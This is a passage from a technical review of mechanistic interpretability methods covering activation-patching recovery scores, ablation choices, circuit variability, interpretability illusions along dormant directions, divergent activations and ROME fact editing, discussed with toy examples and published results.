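| Normal training | 0.87 | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust training | 0.60 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Measured by the area under the recovery curve, the normally trained model has the more compact circuit, but it needs eight times as many connections as the robust model to reach 95% recovery. The robust model reaches 95% with about 6% of its 32,491 connections, so its area on a linear scale of circuit size should be far above 0.60 unless recovery fell again in larger circuits. Elimadi plots the curve on a logarithmic scale and probably measured the area on that scale too, which would give small circuits much more weight than MIB's formula does.

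### How far other choices move the score

Even with the averaging rule fixed, an experimenter can test the same circuit in several ways. One is to run the model on the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit. Another is to run it on the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations. Miller and colleagues point out that the second test lets information from the clean prompt reach the output through connections outside the circuit.

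A chain of two components shows the difference. Let $A$ write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let $B = 2A$ be the outcome. Suppose the claimed circuit is $B$ alone. Restoring $B$'s saved activation in the corrupted run gives the full outcome of 2, a recovery of 100%. Running the clean prompt with $A$ corrupted gives $B = 0$, a recovery of 0%.

The unit of ablation matters for a similar reason. If an experimenter ablates whole components, the remaining ones can still exchange information along connections outside the circuit. Ablating those connections prevents this. Some circuits, including the IOI circuit, are also defined by the token positions at which each component matters. Keeping a component clean at every position tests a larger part of the model than keeping it clean only at those positions.

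Circuits and their errors also differ between repeated searches, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports by how much. The Jaccard index in the table is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that occur in either. The standard deviations are the square roots of the published variances.

| Task | Model | Mean circuit error | Standard deviation | Deviation relative to mean | Jaccard index |
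|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.22 | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.17 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.18 | 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The circuit can vary even when its score is stable. In the first row, the error hardly varies, but a Jaccard index of 0.64 means that two circuits of equal size share only about 78% of their connections. In the last row, GPT-2 small has the smallest absolute deviation in the table but by far the largest relative deviation, 0.40, because the deviation is divided by a mean error close to zero.

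The choice of prompts can matter more than repeated sampling. Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no connections in common. For one prompt, the full model gave plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular ones, and the prompt's own circuit gave them 0.07 more. A circuit from a prompt with another template gave plural verbs 0.22 less probability than singular ones. An average over templates therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind the researcher included, so separate scores for each template are safer.

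### What to report with a recovery score

The most useful numbers to report alongside normalised recovery are the average clean, corrupted and patched outcomes in their original units. Readers can use these three averages to compute the ratio of sums, change the zero point, or see whether the denominator is small. Computing the mean of ratios requires the outcomes for each prompt, so a paper that uses it should publish those outcomes or at least show their distribution.

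For most circuit studies, the ratio of sums is the better main result to report, together with the average absolute gap between the patched and clean outcomes, in which opposite errors don't cancel. If the average total effect is itself near zero, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiment on the order of the names, the ratio is unreliable under any averaging rule, and the study should report only the effect in logits.

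Scores can vary across prompts and across repeated searches, and researchers should state which variation an error bar measures. They should also report their rule for excluding prompts, how many they dropped because the model answered wrongly, how many they dropped because the denominator was small or negative, and what the score would have been with those prompts included. For clipped scores, the result for random circuits of the same size is a more realistic baseline than zero.

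## What a high recovery score does not show

When patching a component recovers 95% of the effect, researchers often conclude that the model computes the behaviour there. Even if the study took all these precautions, they are assuming that the component produces the information instead of just passing it on, that the patch works through a route the model normally uses, and that the patched activations resemble ordinary ones. For a whole circuit, they are also assuming that a good score means similar behaviour. Anyone who then edits the model there also assumes that the best place to restore a behaviour is the best place to change it.

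### Carrying and computing

For any task and any model, copying the whole final residual stream at the last token from the clean run into the corrupted run recovers 100%, because the logits at that position depend on nothing else. If the two prompts differ in a single token, restoring that token's embedding also always recovers 100%. The information has to pass through both places, so these scores don't show where the model works out the answer.

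The residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small is a less extreme case. It contains everything that the earlier layers have written at the last token, so patching it can have a large effect whichever layer wrote the relevant information. Comparing the stream before and after a component is more informative. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* for the signal that encodes whether the repeated name in an IOI prompt came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in activation space so that patching along it produces the intended answer. Patching the stream entering layer 8 made the model switch names in about 11% of cases, compared with about 69% for the stream leaving the layer. Patching the output of the layer's attention did so in about 48% of cases, and patching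 the output of its MLP never did. Attention in layer 8 therefore writes much of the signal.

No single head in that layer could switch the answer, and L8H6 and L8H10 together did so in less than 20% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across all the heads. Counting switched answers probably exaggerates how widely the signal is spread, because it misses shifts in the logit difference that are too small to switch the answer.

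A component that writes a signal at the last token may not have computed it, because attention heads move information between positions. Wang and colleagues had found that earlier heads already record at S2 where the name appeared before. Wu and colleagues found little sign of this. When they trained a single direction on the 16 tokens before the last one, at layer 7, patching it switched only 3% of answers. But the S-inhibition heads in layer 7 may already have copied part of the signal to the last token, which this patch would leave unchanged.

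A high recovery score shows that a site holds enough information, in a form later layers can use, to restore the behaviour in the corrupted run. To claim that a component computes this information, a researcher also has to show that the component's inputs don't already contain it in that form. Path patching into the component can then show which inputs it uses.

### Restoring a behaviour through an unused route

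A feature may correspond to a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron or a whole component, so researchers also patch along directions. If $h$ is a component's activation and $v$ a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h(a') + \big(v \cdot h(a) - v \cdot h(a')\big)\, v$$

Patching an activation only along a direction $v$ leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ at its corrupted value. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can restore a behaviour through a route that is inactive in ordinary runs.

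A small version of their toy network has an input $x$ that reaches the output directly and also feeds a component with two units:

$$(h_1, h_2) = (x, 0), \qquad Y = x + 2h_2$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Let $x$ be 5 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one:

| What is patched | Component's activation | $Y$ | Recovery |
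|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 | 0% |
| First unit | (5, 0) | 1 | 0% |
| Second unit | (1, 0) | 1 | 0% |
| Both units | (5, 0) | 1 | 0% |
| Diagonal direction, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2) | 5 | 100% |

The two prompts differ by 4 in the first unit, so the patch along the diagonal adds 2 to each unit. The disconnected unit determines how far the activation moves, and the dormant unit carries this change to the output. The patch gives full recovery, even though the component never contributes to $Y$ in an ordinary run and patching the whole component gives no recovery.

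The MLP layers of a transformer can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 hidden units but an output of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation, known as the null space of the output matrix, have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find the two directions for the order of the names in their IOI experiment, one in MLP layer 8, which contributes little to the task, and one in the residual stream after that layer. They split each direction into a part that later computation uses and a part that it does not. The table adds the results for these parts to the earlier scores (fractional logit difference decrease, where higher means a more successful patch).

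| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole component | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that it does not read | 0% | 13.9% |

For the MLP layer, "later computation" means the layer's own output matrix. For the residual stream, the split refers only to the queries of the three name movers, because every direction feeds into some later component.

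Without the unread part, the direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect, as the diagonal direction would in the toy network, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. A successful patch of this kind is therefore not evidence that the layer learned anything about the order of the names during training.

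The result for the whole layer is less decisive, because the layer could contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel. Patching only one of them would stop them cancelling. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but consider it unlikely. They argue that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components should contain a misleading direction, and that it would be surprising if all these layers really took part in the computation.

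### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the term. They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that later computation does not use. A direction that follows this variation will often have an unused component, which they see as a fact about the network's geometry and no reason for suspicion.

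Wu and colleagues' main counterexample uses the original toy network, with the direct route treated as a third unit of the same layer. The activation is then $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The third unit is the obvious one to patch, and patching it changes the output from 1 to 5. When they remove the part of this direction that does not affect the output, patching raises the output to only 1.8, so the correct direction fails the test.

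This depends on whether the vector is rescaled. Dropping the unread part shortens it from length 1 to about 0.45, and they patch along the shortened vector. If its length is restored to 1, as a patch along a direction requires, the output reaches 5 and the third unit passes. But the diagonal direction then passes too, because the output is a single number and every direction that affects it has the same readable part. Either way, the test can't separate the right direction from the wrong one in this toy network. It is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP layer's output has 768 dimensions.

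The toy network also shows that what counts as "unused" depends on how one divides the model. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes of the three-unit layer gives the diagonal direction the role of the third unit. Calling the diagonal misleading only makes sense if the component and its bypass are separate. Makelov and colleagues defend this division for transformers by arguing that attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work.

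Wu and colleagues also find the IOI evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, compared with about 85% in their own earlier work on another task and model, so they regard the result as a failure to find anything. A fall of about 50% in the logit difference can mean that the probability of the right name drops only from 50.5% to 50.25%. But Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that a few such contributions together could still change the answer.

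In practice, the two groups agree that GPT-2 small doesn't keep the order of the names in MLP layer 8. A successful patch along a direction shows that an experimenter can control the behaviour by intervening on that direction. To show that the model uses the direction, researchers need to find which components write to it in ordinary runs and which read it. Makelov and colleagues did this for a direction they trained in the residual stream. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

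### Activations that the model never produces

In the two-unit example, the second unit is always zero in ordinary runs, so the patched activation (3, 2) never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, argue that most such patching eventually produces activations that don't occur naturally. If the natural activations of a class fill a circle of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the circle, up to $r\sqrt{2}$ from its centre. This can't happen if the activations instead fill a box aligned with the axes, but it can for any other shape. They also measured three existing methods, including a version of DAS, and each produced activations that were distributed differently from the natural ones.

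A divergent activation can be harmless. If $\psi$ is everything that the network computes after the patch, a deviation $\delta$ makes no difference when

$$\psi(h + \delta) = \psi(h)$$

for all the activations $h$ under study. Whether this is enough depends on the claim. A deviation that leaves the final answer unchanged can still alter a layer in between, which matters if the claim is about that layer. Grant and colleagues call a divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is silent for natural inputs, or if it changes behaviour in some other context.

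One example is a network with three hidden units that classifies an input as A if the units' total activation is above zero, and as B otherwise. Each class has two typical inputs. The patch adds the difference between the two class averages to a B input, a common way to turn one class into another.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
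| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch works on both B inputs, so it scores 100%. It works on the first only by activating unit 3, which no natural input does. On the second, it activates unit 1, as an ordinary A input can.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations and checking whether the effect survives. It disappears in the example, and they take this as confirmation that the divergence caused it. But the nearest mixture for both patched inputs is the average of the two A inputs, which the network doesn't classify as A. The second patch would therefore also fail the check, although it used a natural unit. An average of natural activations may not be natural, as is also the case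 in mean ablation.

A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context variable to the network. With the first patched B input, the network outputs A when this variable is below 0.75, so an experiment limited to those values would not reveal the pathway. Between 0.75 and 1, the network outputs C, which it never does for unpatched inputs in that range.

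As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence between patched and natural activations without lowering the success rate of the patches. In small artificial tasks, directions trained with less divergence also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues warn that hidden pathways may remain even when the divergence is reduced, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

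A patching result shows how the network responds to the patched activation, however unnatural that activation is. To extend the result to ordinary runs, a researcher should report how far the patched activations are from natural ones, check whether the patch activates normally silent units, and repeat the patch in other contexts.

### Choosing the wrong circuit

Testing a circuit alters far more activations than patching one direction does, because replacing everything outside the circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion and tests whether it leads researchers to prefer the wrong circuit.

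They compared circuits of equal size in two ways. Faithfulness was the similarity between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's on 100 prompts, measured by KL divergence. The held-out criterion, $Q$, was the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, $Q$ was instead the share of answers that were correct. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness has the lower $Q$.

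To keep search algorithms out of the comparison, they started from known circuits and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with others. They measured faithfulness with three kinds of replacement activations outside the circuit, but always measured $Q$ with activations from other prompts. The table shows how many pairs of edited circuits were misranked in pretrained language models, and the average loss in $Q$, in percentage points, from choosing the more faithful circuit in a misranked pair.

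| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (loss 2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

The more faithful circuit was the worse one in more than half of the pairs when zero ablation was used on the Greater-Than task. Resample ablation misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits found by four automatic search methods, well above the rates for edited circuits.

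Some misranking is expected, because KL divergence depends on all the probabilities and $Q$ depends only on the chosen answer. Some of the losses are also tiny. Under resample ablation, the average loss in misranked pairs that included the published IOI circuit was 0.33 points. Geng and colleagues ran each prompt with three sets of replacement activations, so that loss amounts to one answer out of 300. Larger losses are harder to dismiss, and 333 pairs of edited circuits across the four tasks lost at least 5 points under the same ablation.

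$Q$ also comes from a circuit running with replaced activations, so the large losses under mean and zero ablation show that two interventions give different results, but not which is right. InterpBench gives better evidence because the mechanisms in its small models are known. In one of its tasks, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the pairs that compared the true mechanism with an edited circuit, at an average loss of 61 points. Geng and colleagues also restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent misrankings, which reversed 96 of them. This supports context distortion as a cause, but they selected these cases, so the figure isn't an estimate for misrankings in general.

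A faithful circuit reproduces the chosen outcome on the tested prompts with the chosen replacements. To show that the circuit behaves like the model, researchers also need to find that the two agree on new prompts and under more than one kind of replacement.

### Other wordings of the same task

Trying a circuit on new prompts from the same template is a mild test, because the model might use other components when the wording changes. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites Nainani and colleagues (2024) as evidence that circuits found on one fixed template don't always generalise to paraphrases. It proposes finding circuits directly from paraphrases, without corrupted prompts.

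Their method computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect that loss. They used 100 examples of each task with five paraphrases per example, averaged the gradients over the paraphrases, and extracted the directions that the examples share. A head ranks high if it accounts for much of these directions and the gradients in its layer agree. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit.

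The gradients of the five paraphrases agreed much more on some tasks than on others. Zhang and colleagues measured how consistently a weight's gradient had the same sign across the paraphrases, on a scale where random signs would score 0.375 and perfect agreement 1. The average score was 0.76 for a version of subject–verb agreement, 0.62 for IOI and 0.54 for a task about the colours of objects. They also divided the typical distance between the gradients of two paraphrases by the distance between the average gradients of two different examples. This ratio was 0.13 for the same subject–verb task, 0.57 for IOI and 0.81 for the colours task, so rewording a colours prompt changed the gradient almost as much as switching to another example.

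These figures suggest that what matters in the model is partly independent of wording, though less so for IOI than for grammar. But agreement between gradients doesn't show that a circuit found on one wording still works on another. Nor does Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, which ranks the methods by patching with ordinary clean and corrupted prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher's comparison of subject–verb circuits is more direct evidence, since the circuits for two groups of templates shared almost no connections. A circuit's recovery score applies only to its template until someone tests the circuit on other wordings. A simple test is to find the circuit on one set of wordings, keep it fixed, and measure its recovery on another.

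### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching could locate where a model stores a fact, that place should be the natural one to edit. Meng and colleagues followed this reasoning in 2022. After using causal tracing to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, they changed them with a method called ROME, which adds a small correction to the output matrix $W$ of one MLP layer:

$$W' = W + b\,c^\top$$

For a hidden activation $h$, the layer then writes an extra $(c \cdot h)\,b$ to the residual stream. The vector $c$ responds to the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and $b$ pushes the model towards the new answer, such as Rome.

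According to Makelov and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that ROME also works in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. The success of such edits is therefore weaker evidence of the fact's location than it first seemed.

Makelov and colleagues explain this with the dormant pathway. Patching an MLP layer along a direction $v$ also reads one number from the hidden activation and writes a fixed vector, $Wv$, in proportion to that number. An edit therefore needs only a hidden activation that identifies the subject and an output that favours the new answer. Many MLP layers probably have both, whether or not they normally retrieve the fact.

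To test this, they approximated ROME edits in GPT-2 XL by interventions along a single direction. The edits and interventions had very similar effects in layers 20 to 35, which are all later than layer 15, where the indirect effect measured by Meng and colleagues peaked. They measured success by how far the new answer's probability moved from its original value towards 1. This score fell below 0.001 when they removed the part of each direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. The interventions therefore depended almost entirely on that part, as did the intervention on the MLP layer in the IOI task.

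They also trained separate directions that each replaced one fact with another. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may not work for any other pair. This is a good reason not to treat such a direction as the model's representation of a fact. The objection does little to weaken the point about editing, because an edit that works for only one fact can still succeed in a layer that never stored that fact.

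An edit, unlike an experiment meant to explain the model, is supposed to change how the model works, so using a dormant pathway is not a fault in itself. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact. Makelov and colleagues didn't test whether facts that depend on the edited one also changed, so their results don't show that all these layers are equally good places to edit.

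A high indirect effect at a layer is a reason to try editing there. To find the best layer, researchers have to make the same edit in several layers and compare the results on reworded questions, facts that should change along with the edited one, and facts that should stay the same.
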